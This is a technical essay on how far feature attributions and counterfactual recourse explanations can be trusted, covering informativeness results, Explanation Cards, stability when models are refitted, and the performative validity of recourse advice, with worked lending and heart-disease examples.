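An attribution can be stable over a realistic step and still give bad advice. Suppose a model scores patients' risk of heart disease from their age and whether they get chest pain (angina) when they exercise. Let $a$ be age in decades. Patients without angina get a score of $3a$, and patients with angina get $20 - a$. If the background is a 40-year-old without angina, the SHAP values for patients with angina are $a - 4$ for age and $12 - 2a$ for angina.

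| Patient with angina | SHAP value for age | SHAP value for angina | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Aged 50 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Aged 60 | 2 | 0 | 14 |

These values are very stable, since one more year of age changes them by only 0.1 and 0.2. But for everyone in the table, the predicted risk falls with age while the SHAP value for age rises, so a doctor comparing these patients will probably conclude that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. The value for age rises because it averages an effect of 3 points per decade without angina and −1 with it. The rest of the change goes into the value for angina. The doctor's conclusion would be correct if the two features didn't interact, but the values for age don't show whether they do.

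### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about the model. The recipient may already know something, for example that the model is linear or that it is a tree with at most three levels of splits. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that fit this knowledge. Once she learns her own prediction and then receives an explanation $\mathcal{E}$, the models that remain possible are

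$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} &= \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\},\\
\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} &= \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x) = \mathcal{E}(f, x)\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

An explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first. Günther and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels. Draw $n$ random people $x_1, \dots, x_n$, toss a coin to give each one a label $\sigma_k$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the function in the set that matches the labels best:

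$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sigma_k\, g(x_k)\right].$$

A set of functions has high complexity if it contains a good match for every pattern of labels. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because that function can't change with the coin tosses.

Suppose there is one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the applicant knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. Her value is 0.5 and she knows her prediction. At another random value, the possible lines can be above or below her prediction by at most the distance from 0.5. That distance is 0.25 on average, so the complexity for $n = 1$ is 0.25. The gradient is the slope, so once she knows it, only one line is possible. The complexity drops to 0, so the gradient is informative.

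A lender could explain a rejection by repeating the applicant's score. Günther and colleagues point out that this explanation would be perfectly faithful to the model but wouldn't rule out any possibility she hadn't already ruled out. Highlighting her largest feature value without consulting the model wouldn't rule out anything new either.

Ruling out a few models isn't enough either. A decision tree's gradient is 0 except where the tree splits, so a gradient of 0 excludes only trees that split exactly at the applicant's values. The remaining trees can still fit random labels just as well.

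### Why a slope or an approved profile reveals so little

If the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable, the model's gradient isn't informative. We can start with the function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that best fits the random labels. Almost certainly, none of the random people has exactly the applicant's feature values, so a small region around her contains none of them. We can bend the function within this region until it has the required slope at her position. This doesn't change its values for the random people, so functions with the required gradient can fit the labels equally well.

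This problem exists even for models that are almost linear. The function $2s + 0.01\sin(1000s)$ stays within 0.01 of $2s$, but its slope varies between −8 and 12. Gradients become informative if the slope and its rate of change are both bounded, as in the smoothness bounds. If the slope at the applicant's position is 1 and changes by at most 0.5 per unit, any increase of less than 4 will raise her output.

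A counterfactual explanation has a similar weakness. It tells the applicant about one approved profile, but a continuous model can fit that profile and everyone else's data and still reject profiles close to it. She learns more if she also knows the profile's score and a limit on how fast the score can change. For example, if the lender approves scores of 8 or more, the profile scores 9, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs, then every input within 0.5 of the profile is also approved.

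If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest approved profile, the applicant also learns that any smaller change will fail, but not whether she can safely go past the recommended change. Programs such as DiCE don't guarantee that the profile they find is the nearest.

SHAP isn't informative for trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses predictions from the whole population. Marginal SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can fit everyone else in boxes small enough to avoid those points and still have the required average. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, because fitting other people then uses up the splits needed to adjust the average freely.

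Additivity alone is not enough for an attribution to be read as advice. In an additive model, the SHAP value for savings depends only on savings. But if the function for savings may have any number of splits, we can't infer its value at 1.01 from its value at 1.00. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth.

A lender can also add information to the explanation instead of restricting the model. If it reports a gradient with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, the explanation is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes. The applicant then learns something about the model beyond her own position.

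### How much the result proves

Günther and colleagues conclude that unless a developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current explanations. This seems too strong for some applicants. The theorems assume that features vary continuously, and complexity measures what the recipient learns about randomly drawn people, so a single approved profile counts as no information even if it is useful to the applicant who receives it. The 24-year-old with three loans can match an approved profile exactly by finding a guarantor. If the model stays the same, she will get the loan, even if she knows nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

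With savings and income, though, hardly anyone will match a recommended profile exactly, and an applicant who takes two years to save will also be two years older. She therefore needs to know that the advice works in a region around the profile. The negative results also apply to good-faith explanations and to any number of uninformative explanations taken together, so a lender can't avoid them by sending her several counterfactuals.

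The result also depends on what the recipient knows. A lender might use 100 trees with three levels of splits each, which is far from unlimited depth. The applicant usually doesn't know this, so the lender would have to tell her.

### Three things people assume

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) look at how people would read an explanation. In their example, a bank tells a 32-year-old with an income of 50,000 dollars and a balance of 4,000 to raise her balance to 14,000. She decides to earn 55,000 and save 5,000 a year. She assumes that a higher income won't hurt her and that the advice will still work when she is 34. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people similar advice.

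We can assume that similar people get the same main reason only if the model's attributions are locally stable. The earlier tree that adds 4 points once savings reach 2 isn't stable, because the SHAP value for savings jumps from −4 to 0 at that threshold. If two applicants on either side of it both have a SHAP value of −2 for income, savings is the main reason for one and income for the other. Such a model can be additive and never lower the score as savings rise, so neither additivity nor monotonicity ensures stability.

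Doctors and engineers often plot many people's SHAP values for one feature against their values of that feature, and they assume that changing the feature alone would move a prediction along this curve. This assumption requires an additive model, in which the SHAP value is the feature's own function minus a constant, so the curve shows exactly how the prediction changes. Conversely, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, completeness makes the prediction a sum of single-feature functions. The heart model isn't additive because the effect of age depends on angina. Even with an additive model, an applicant who receives only her own scores sees one point on each curve and can't tell which way the curve slopes.

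The assumption that increasing a favorable feature never lowers the score requires the model to be monotonic in that feature. Additivity and smoothness don't guarantee this. For example, suppose an additive, smooth model outputs $i + 4s - s^2$, where $i$ is income and $s$ is savings, and the lender approves scores of at least 6.5. The applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 1 scores 6. If she raises her savings to 2, she scores 7 and gets the loan, but if she raises them to 3, she scores 6 again and is rejected.

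Günther and colleagues prove that knowing approval continues in one direction from the recommended profile isn't informative on its own. The guarantee covers only a line, and the applicant will leave that line if her age or another feature changes. If the whole model is monotone in every feature, approval extends to everyone who is at least as good as the recommended profile in every respect, which is a much more useful guarantee.

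### The loan card

Günther and colleagues propose that providers add an Explanation Card to each explanation. On the card, the provider specifies the region in which the explanation holds and the conclusions the recipient can draw from it.

Their loan card is for an applicant from the South German Credit dataset who has no savings. It advises her to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice works as long as her savings are above 100 marks and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits don't affect the prediction, but changes to her job or the number of people who depend on her might. According to the card, similar applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same advice.

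These regions come from a decision tree. The software uses DiCE to find an approved profile, then follows the tree's splits to the box that contains it. The tree approves everyone in this box, so this is the region where the advice leads to a loan. To find similar applicants for whom the same change works, the software shifts the approved box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own rejected box.

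Suppose the tree rejects people with savings below 2.5 and approves those with savings from 2.5 to 4. An applicant with savings of 1 learns that she should save 2 more. Shifting the approved range back by 2 gives a range from 0.5 to 2. Everyone in that range is currently rejected, so the same advice works for all of them. It fails for someone with savings of 2.2, who would end up at 4.2, outside the approved range.

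The regions are conservative because the software checks only one approved box. An applicant who opens a checking account would leave that box, but she might end up in another approved one. The card could therefore discourage her from opening an account that would do no harm. Its wording is conditional, but people could easily read it as a warning against checking accounts.

Günther and colleagues computed these regions only for single decision trees. In the 20-tree random forest they used to illustrate the problem, working even more hours than recommended could reverse an approval. For a forest, one could intersect the boxes from all the trees, but the resulting region would generally shrink as trees are added. A card with a tiny region would at least show that the advice is fragile, though the applicant would still need better advice.

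### The SHAP card

The second card is for a doctor who wants to check a prediction of heart disease. Günther and colleagues trained several models on a public heart dataset. With a random forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, some patients had positive SHAP values for age while others of about the same age had negative ones. With 100 boosted trees of depth 3, the values were much more stable, but for one patient the curve was still misleading because it rose with age, while the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers changed only age.

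To build the card, the software finds the 50 patients nearest to the one in question and draws a box around them. It plots their SHAP values for each feature and fits a line through them. It then takes each neighbour $x_k$, varies one feature within the box while keeping the others fixed, and shifts the resulting prediction curve so that it passes through that neighbour's SHAP value:

$$c_k(t) = f(t, \text{other features of } x_k) - f(x_k) + \phi_j(x_k).$$

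The highest and lowest of these curves form an envelope. If the model is additive, all the curves coincide and the envelope has no width. In the heart model with angina, if the neighbours all have angina and are between 40 and 60, their SHAP values for age lie on a rising line between 0 and 2. But their prediction curves fall with age, and the envelope is 4 points wide at every age. The card would show the doctor that the rising line can't be trusted.

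This check is useful, but it covers only the 50 neighbours, so another patient inside the box could behave differently. The box can also be large. In the printed example, it contains men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325. If the provider has already calculated how this patient's prediction changes with age, it could show the doctor that curve, which answers the question without SHAP.

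The theory behind the card allows a model to be only roughly additive within the box. Suppose that, for each of the $d$ features, knowing a patient's value for the feature leaves a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in its SHAP value, averaged over the box. An additive model can then approximate the predictions with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1. An error of that size could easily move a predicted probability near the threshold to the other side.

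Günther and colleagues also prove that locally stable SHAP values are informative, but informativeness is a low standard. Suppose an applicant has a predicted probability of 0.3, and the card guarantees that each of ten SHAP values changes by at most 0.05 within a region. Because the values are complete, the prediction there can't rise above 0.8. The explanation counts as informative because it rules out models that predict more than 0.8 in this region, but the prediction could still be on either side of a 0.5 threshold. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

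Nobody has yet tested the cards with users. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to study how people interpret explanations and whether cards reduce mistakes. They cite earlier research in which people found counterfactuals with regions easier to understand, which is encouraging for the loan card. The SHAP card is more technical, as they concede, because a doctor has to read a scatter plot, a fitted line and an envelope for every feature. They suggest that cards could also help companies meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but cards would achieve little if people misread them.

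### Models that are additive or monotone by design

A lender can build the required properties into the model instead of checking a complicated model around each applicant. Additivity is easy to arrange. Günther and colleagues got an additive heart model by boosting 300 trees with one split each. Each tree uses only one feature, so their sum is additive. The model's SHAP curves show exactly how the prediction responds to each feature, but they have steps, so neighbours can still get different scores.

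A lender can also require that the model's output never fall as savings rise. This can reduce accuracy, but only if the true relationship isn't monotone. Suppose equally large groups with low, medium and high savings repay at rates of 60%, 70% and 65%. The monotone fit with the smallest squared error predicts 60% for the first group and 67.5% for the other two. A lender that approves anyone with a predicted repayment rate of at least 67% would now approve the high savers, whom it would otherwise have rejected. This is an improvement if the dip to 65% was noise, but if the dip was real, the lender is now approving a group whose repayment rate is below its 67% threshold.

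Additivity, monotonicity and smoothness together justify all three assumptions, at least over the range where the slopes stay similar. The linear model $2s + i$ is the simplest example. But these properties concern only the model, so they don't show whether the applicant can save more or how a new job would affect her other features.

### Predicting an intervention in advance

A more general test of an attribution is to use it to predict what an intervention will do and then carry out the intervention. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call this agreement. Let $\Delta \ell$ be the observed change in the model's output and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ the change that the attribution scores imply. Agreement requires

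$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

for every intervention in a stated set, with a tolerance $\xi$.

When the applicant raised her savings from 1 to 3, her SHAP value for savings predicted the gain exactly under the linear model but was off by 1 under the product model.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built agreement into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. A separate system called Atlas first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognize. Steerling-8B represents these concepts in a layer just before the output. The score (the logit) of each possible next token is the sum of a known contribution from each concept and a remainder that no concept accounts for. If someone turns a concept up or down and leaves the others alone, the attribution predicts the change in a token's score exactly, so $\xi =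 0$.

Agreement is one of five conditions in the paper. The attributed parts must also belong to the computation that produces the output, and training must have covered the kinds of changes used in the test. People must be able to recognize what each part represents, and the labelled parts must account for enough of the output. If a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the label is misleading even though the attribution still correctly predicts the effect of changing the concept.

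Exact agreement is also limited to edits of the concept layer, whereas a user who rewrites the prompt will probably change many concepts at once. Madsen and colleagues define the score of a word in the prompt as the change in the output from masking that word. The score is therefore exact for masking one word, but masking two words need not change the output by the sum of their scores. Steerling-8B's training included masked text, so masking a word at least does not give it a new kind of input.

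### Testing SHAP on a language model's internal features

For models without such a design, researchers have to test agreement afterwards. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal state as 32,768 mostly inactive features. They then trained two small models, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network.

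SHAP explained the probes' predictions. Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed the same features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this raised the score for the word "wonderful" compared with "awful". In the main test, they increased 116 features one at a time. Features with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. SHAP didn't reliably predict whether the effect would be positive or negative. On the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much more closely with each other, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

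However, this isn't a clean test of SHAP, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions changed GPT-2. An explanation can be exactly right about a probe and wrong about the language model, just as a lender would mislead applicants if it explained a simple substitute for the model it actually uses.

The direction test also has a flaw for the linear probe, because it used SHAP values averaged over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those reviews and in the background reviews. Both samples came from the same dataset, so that difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly chance. Averaging therefore removes the direction even if every individual SHAP value is correct. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. SHAP values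 for individual reviews did better than the averages, but their correlations with direction stayed below 0.15, so averaging doesn't explain all of the poor result.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited reviews so that they knew which change had caused the shift in sentiment. They measured how often SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation hadn't, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79% when they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, but only 52% when they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that about 87% of activations are zero anyway, so a feature that the deletion switches off looks much like the background and gets a score near zero.

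The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task, and many of the correlations were not significant after correction for multiple testing. It is weak evidence about SHAP in lending, where the features are inputs that the lender can change and test directly. But predicting an effect and then measuring it is a sound approach, and a lender could apply it to its own explanations with little effort.

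### What simpler models cost in accuracy

The main argument against additive models is that they may predict worse. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) systematically reviewed studies that compared additive models with neural networks on real tabular data. Additive models remained competitive, particularly on smaller datasets, and the difference in performance was modest for many applications.

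But neural networks may be the wrong comparison. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform them on tabular data. It also says that additive models lose performance when combinations of many features dominate, and that boosting greatly improves performance but reduces interpretability. An additive model that performs only slightly worse than a neural network could therefore be further behind the boosted trees that a lender would otherwise use.

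Additive models with interactions seem to close some of this gap. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one on TALENT, a large collection of tabular tasks, where it ranked in the top third against 29 other methods for regression and 32 for classification. They also report that the additive structure helped when they compared the model with LightGBM, a strong boosting method, on data that differed from the training data. This could matter to a lender whose applicants change over time.

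These results don't show that strictly additive models do equally well, because this model includes interactions between features and would also allow the product model $s \times i$. A lender can plot the joint effect of two features, but the plot may not help much. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that standard methods learn joint effects too irregular for practitioners to interpret, and restricts each joint effect to a simple bell-shaped form. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and slightly less accurate than models with unrestricted pairs.

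None of these comparisons measures how much predictive accuracy a model loses when it is required to be monotonic. The loss probably depends on which features the lender constrains. It is hard to think of a good reason why more savings should count against an applicant, but both very young and very old applicants might be riskier than average, so age is a poor candidate for the constraint.

For language models, the evidence comes from the developer of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of less training. To measure the effect of interpretability more directly, they trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range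 of computing power. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as scale increased. Independent replication would make this result more convincing. The result is also weak evidence about lending, where strict additivity would remove all interactions between the inputs.

Lost accuracy also harms applicants. If a simpler model makes one more mistake per 100 decisions, a lender with 10,000 applicants makes 100 more mistakes, and some of these will be rejections of people who would have repaid. Better advice for the others doesn't obviously make up for that. But part of the complicated model's advantage may come from quirks that won't last, and its explanations may lead many people to try changes that don't work.

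A lender could settle much of this by fitting an additive model with sensible monotone constraints and comparing its accuracy with that of its best boosted model on its own data. With only 1,000 applicants, as in the German credit dataset, the difference may well be small enough to make the additive model the better choice. If the difference is large, the interactions probably matter, and an additive model would give clear advice based on worse decisions. The lender should then keep the interactions and test each recommended change, along with similar changes, on the model that makes the decision.

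## Whether an explanation survives when the model is refitted

Testing a recommended change on the lender's model helps only if the lender still uses that model when the applicant reapplies. Saving enough money may take her a year or two, and by then the lender may have refitted the model on newer data. Even if the new model is just as accurate, the explanation for its decision can differ, and so can the effect of the change she made.

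### Two features that trade places

Suppose a lender predicts how much people will repay from their current savings, $s$, and their average bank balance over the past year, $b$. Both are in standard deviations from the mean and have a correlation of 0.98. If they are equally informative about repayment, these two models have the same expected error:

$$f_1 = 2s + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2 = s + 2b.$$

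The second model is the first with the features swapped. Because the features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them can't change the expected error. The two predictions differ by $s - b$, which has a standard deviation of only 0.2, compared with about 3 for the predictions themselves.

An applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both features scores −3 under both models. Her SHAP values are −2 for savings and −1 for balance under the first model, and the reverse under the second, so refitting can change the main reason in her letter without changing her prediction. It also changes how much an increase in savings raises her score. If the lender approves scores of −1 or higher, raising her savings by one unit gets her the loan under the first model. Under the second, it raises her score only to −2, at least until her average balance rises too.

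Estimating the weights precisely can take a lot of data. If other influences on repayment have a standard deviation of 3, a linear regression on 1,000 applicants estimates the difference between the two weights with a standard error of about 0.95. So when the true weights are equal, one fit can easily produce $2s + b$ and the next $s + 2b$.

### A theorem about rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility*, an unreviewed preprint by independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, contains a theorem about this problem. It defines three properties of a feature ranking. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher attribution. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features; "complete" here does not refer to SHAP values adding up.

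If two models disagree about how to order a pair of features, no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable. A complete ranking has to put either savings or balance first, and a stable one has to keep that order for both models, so it will be unfaithful to one of them. This proof is correct, but its conclusion nearly follows from the definitions. The practical question is how often equally good models disagree.

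The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but its more precise predictions are less well supported. For boosted trees, it derives that when two features have correlation $\rho$, the favoured one should get $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's score, which is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In its own corresponding simulations, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth. It also describes ranking correlated features as a coin flip, but in another simulation at the same correlation, retrained models disagreed about a pair only 18.7% of the time.

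The proof checker Lean verified the main theorem. That makes a logical error unlikely, but it doesn't show that real models satisfy the assumptions behind the numerical predictions.

### Averaging over many models

DASH, the preprint's remedy, trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them. The lender still uses its original model for decisions. Interchangeable features should get similar averages, and DASH reports them as tied. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced disagreement about the features' order from 18.7% to 3.7%.

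The tie is essential because, if two features are interchangeable, training more models brings their averages closer together but chance still decides which one ends up slightly ahead. The low rate of 3.7% probably means that the training sample happened to favour one feature, and a new sample might favour the other. Averaging can also require many models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size still swapped places 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped swapping only at 50.

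A larger problem for a rejected applicant is that the average describes the training procedure rather than the single model that rejected her. In the example, her averaged scores would be −1.5 for both features, although $2s + b$ weights savings twice as heavily. A US lender has to give its actual reasons, so it would need to be careful about putting the averaged scores in a letter.

Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, raises the same objection to averaging. The main experiment used logistic regression on the same breast cancer data, split into training and test sets in ten different ways. For each split, Bensmail fitted the model 1,000 times with varying penalties on large weights and grouped the resulting models by their SHAP values. Every split produced two groups with similar accuracy. In the split examined most closely, the average explanation fell between the groups, where there were few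 models. Two groups also appeared on synthetic data with uncorrelated features, so correlation isn't the only reason explanations change.

With a fixed penalty, only one group remained. This had to happen, because the fitting procedure is deterministic and every run on a split then produces the same model. The two groups may also be partly an artefact of the grouping method, which first subtracts the average explanation and rescales each vector to length 1. If the explanations were spread evenly along a straight line, these steps would move everything on one side of the average to one point and everything on the other side to another, so a smooth range would look like two tight groups.

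The differences between models' predictions for individual patients don't depend on the grouping method. In one split, one model gave a patient a 72% probability of a malignant tumour and another gave the same patient 4%. The two models' predictions differed by more than 30 percentage points for 15 of about 170 test patients. A lender that changes its settings when it refits its model could therefore reverse its decisions on some applicants, even if the model's overall accuracy stays the same.

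### Retraining on newer data

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, study what happens when the data change. They bound how far a neural network's weights can move, from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, when training continues on a shifted dataset:

$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{K\,d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C.$$

Here $K$ is an upper limit on the steepness of the original model, $d(D_1, D_2)$ is the total distance between matched records in the old and new data, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, and $C$ is a small constant. Quadrupling $\gamma$ halves the first term. The average change in the gradients is at most proportional to the change in the weights. The proof assumes that training has a unique best solution, which neural networks often lack, so the bound is more useful for choosing training settings than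 for predicting exact changes.

Meyer and colleagues also retrained networks from scratch. For the home-equity loan and income data, they added a little random noise to the training records. For the life-expectancy data, they added more recent years. The table shows how often the old and new models gave a person the same top three features with the same signs.

| Explanation | Life expectancy | Home-equity loans | Income |
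|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 18% | 7% | 62% |
| LIME | 27% | 18% | 86% |
| SHAP | 13% | 19% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 91% | 90% | 96% |

The income data have only six features, which makes agreement easier. Some of the disagreement for LIME and SHAP may be sampling noise. But Meyer and colleagues started both rounds of training from the same random weights, so a lender that doesn't may see larger changes.

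Stronger weight decay made the gradients much more stable. On the life expectancy data, their average change fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.150 with a little and 0.003 with more. Part of this fall may reflect smaller gradients, because weight decay tends to flatten the model. Continuing to train the old model also kept the weights closer to their old values than starting again did, although it did less to stabilize the gradients.

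The listed reasons for a rejection can stay the same when a model is refitted, even if the applicant now needs a larger change to be approved. When the lender in the first example refitted $2s + i$ as $s + 1.5i$, savings remained the main reason for the applicant's rejection, but raising them to 3 was no longer enough. Meyer and colleagues' assumption that an unchanged explanation will probably remain useful as advice therefore doesn't always hold.

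### When the advice changes the data

The explanations themselves can also change the data, when many people follow the same advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. In its past data, suitable applicants often have a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company could therefore advise rejected applicants to get the degree or be more active on GitHub.

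The degree teaches people to program, so it should remain a good sign that an applicant is qualified. GitHub activity is easy to fake with software that submits trivial changes (commits) every day. Suppose 100 applicants without a degree are very active and 80 of them are qualified. The model accepts a group if at least half its members are qualified, so it accepts all 100. Then 100 rejected applicants, of whom 10 are qualified, install the software. Now 90 of the 200 active applicants are qualified, or 45%, and the refitted model rejects all of them. The people who followed the advice gain nothing, and the 80 qualified applicants who were already active lose their interviews.

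Advice is performatively valid if the refitted model accepts every profile that the old model accepted, whatever the mix of old records and records from people who acted on the advice. König and colleagues assume that the refitted model is the best possible one for the new data and that the probability needed for acceptance stays the same.

### What each method tries to achieve

Let $\hat L = 1$ mean that the model accepts someone and $L = 1$ that the person is actually qualified. A superscript $p$ marks values after the action, and $t$ is the required chance of success. König and colleagues compare three methods, each of which looks for the cheapest option that meets its own condition:

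$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{counterfactual explanation:}\quad & \hat L(x') = 1,\\
\text{causal recourse:}\quad & P\big(\hat L(X^p) = 1 \mid x, do(a)\big) \ge t,\\
\text{improvement-focused causal recourse:}\quad & P\big(L^p = 1 \mid x, do(a)\big) \ge t.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two conditions concern only the model's decision, so either method could recommend fake commits if they are the easiest option. Improvement-focused recourse requires that the recommended action will probably make the applicant qualified, so it would never recommend fake commits, which don't make her a better programmer. If the model is accurate, an applicant who becomes qualified will probably also be accepted.

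### When the old and new models agree

König and colleagues prove that advice is performatively valid if

$$A \perp L^p \mid X^p,$$

where $A$ is the action a person took, if any. In words, if we already know someone's features after the action, learning what she did to get them tells us nothing more about whether she is qualified. GitHub activity fails this test. If two applicants have the same activity but one used the software, she is less likely to be qualified.

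Without hidden confounders, the condition can fail in only two ways, and both involve effect variables, which are features caused by the outcome. GitHub activity is an example, because good programmers tend to be active there. The first way is for the advice to recommend changing an effect variable directly. The second, which is less obvious, is for the decision or the advice to depend on an effect variable, even if the advice is to change a cause.

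An example from the paper shows how the second failure works. Everyone has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, or above 0.45 if they have a degree. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, and people without one are active exactly when they are qualified. The model accepts all active applicants, so it accepts everyone with a degree, though only 55% of them are qualified.

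The rejected applicants therefore all have autonomy below 0.55. If they get a degree, only the roughly 18% with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. If they make up a fifth of the degree holders in the new data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 48%, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. The degree helped some people, but the group that got it had little autonomy because it was made up of applicants who lacked GitHub activity.

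Improvement-focused recourse can avoid this problem if it uses everything known about the applicant. Given her inactivity on GitHub, a degree gives her only an 18% chance of becoming qualified, so the method wouldn't recommend it if the required chance were 50%. Calculating this takes the full causal equations. A simpler version needs only the causal graph, but it ignores features that the action would change, including her GitHub activity, so it would estimate her chance at 55% and recommend the degree.

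König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice that leaves effect variables alone is always valid. The first is that the hidden influences are redrawn after the action, as when a psychiatric patient's risk depends partly on that day's weather. The second is that people's features give the same information about their hidden influences before and after the action. Linear models with additive noise satisfy the second condition. The degree example violates it because GitHub activity reveals autonomy only in people without a degree.

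### How much acceptance fell in the experiments

König and colleagues ran experiments in five synthetic settings and one based on college admissions data, where the model predicted first-year grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the outcome. The synthetic settings differed in whether the relationships were linear and in how noise entered. The researchers generated advice for 5,000 rejected people in each synthetic setting and 1,000 in the college setting, then refitted the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who followed the advice. The table shows the percentage-point change in these people's acceptance rate from the old model to the new one.

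| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College admissions | −81 | −81 | 0 |

These results are for the versions of the causal methods that use full equations. With only the graph, causal recourse did about as badly, except that it lost 1 point instead of 16 in the fourth setting. Improvement-focused recourse lost nothing in either version. In the cubic setting, its equation-based version changed how features related to qualification, but in the applicants' favour.

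The drops are very large, but the experiments were designed to expose the problem. König and colleagues assigned a lower cost to changing the effect variable, so the first two methods recommended changing it. If changing a cause has the lower cost, those methods may recommend that instead and do better. The fourth setting also shows that advice to change an effect variable doesn't always fail badly. The college results come from a linear causal model fitted to real records, so no students followed the advice and reapplied.

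Improvement-focused recourse also takes more effort here, since the effect variable was easier to change. The extra effort seems justified when the easier action would stop working after a refit. But someone who needs only one decision, before the next refit, might reasonably prefer the easier action.

### What the guarantee assumes

Improvement-focused recourse needs at least a causal graph, and lenders rarely have one. To avoid giving advice about effect variables, a lender only has to know whether each feature is a cause or a consequence of creditworthiness. Even that can be hard to determine. A record of late payments is largely a consequence of money problems, but the resulting fees can make those problems worse. Removing all effect variables from the model would give a stronger guarantee but could greatly reduce accuracy, as König and colleagues acknowledge.

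Assuming that the refitted model is optimal rules out the instability described at the start of this section. Even if savings help people repay, a refit on 1,000 applicants could shift weight from savings to average balance and halve the benefit of saving more. A lender also normally sees repayment only from people it approved, so it could learn that advice was bad only after lending to people who followed it. Early followers might therefore get loans while later ones are rejected.

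A fixed threshold is unrealistic when places are limited. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers a decision-maker that keeps its scoring model but accepts only a fixed share of applicants. Suppose a lender funds the ten best applicants and the tenth has a score of 8. If five rejected applicants each do just enough to reach 8, six people tie for the last loan. If the lender picks one at random, each has a one-in-six chance, even though all five newcomers met the target the lender gave them. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) studies a similar problem in which the threshold shifts as people repeatedly reapply.

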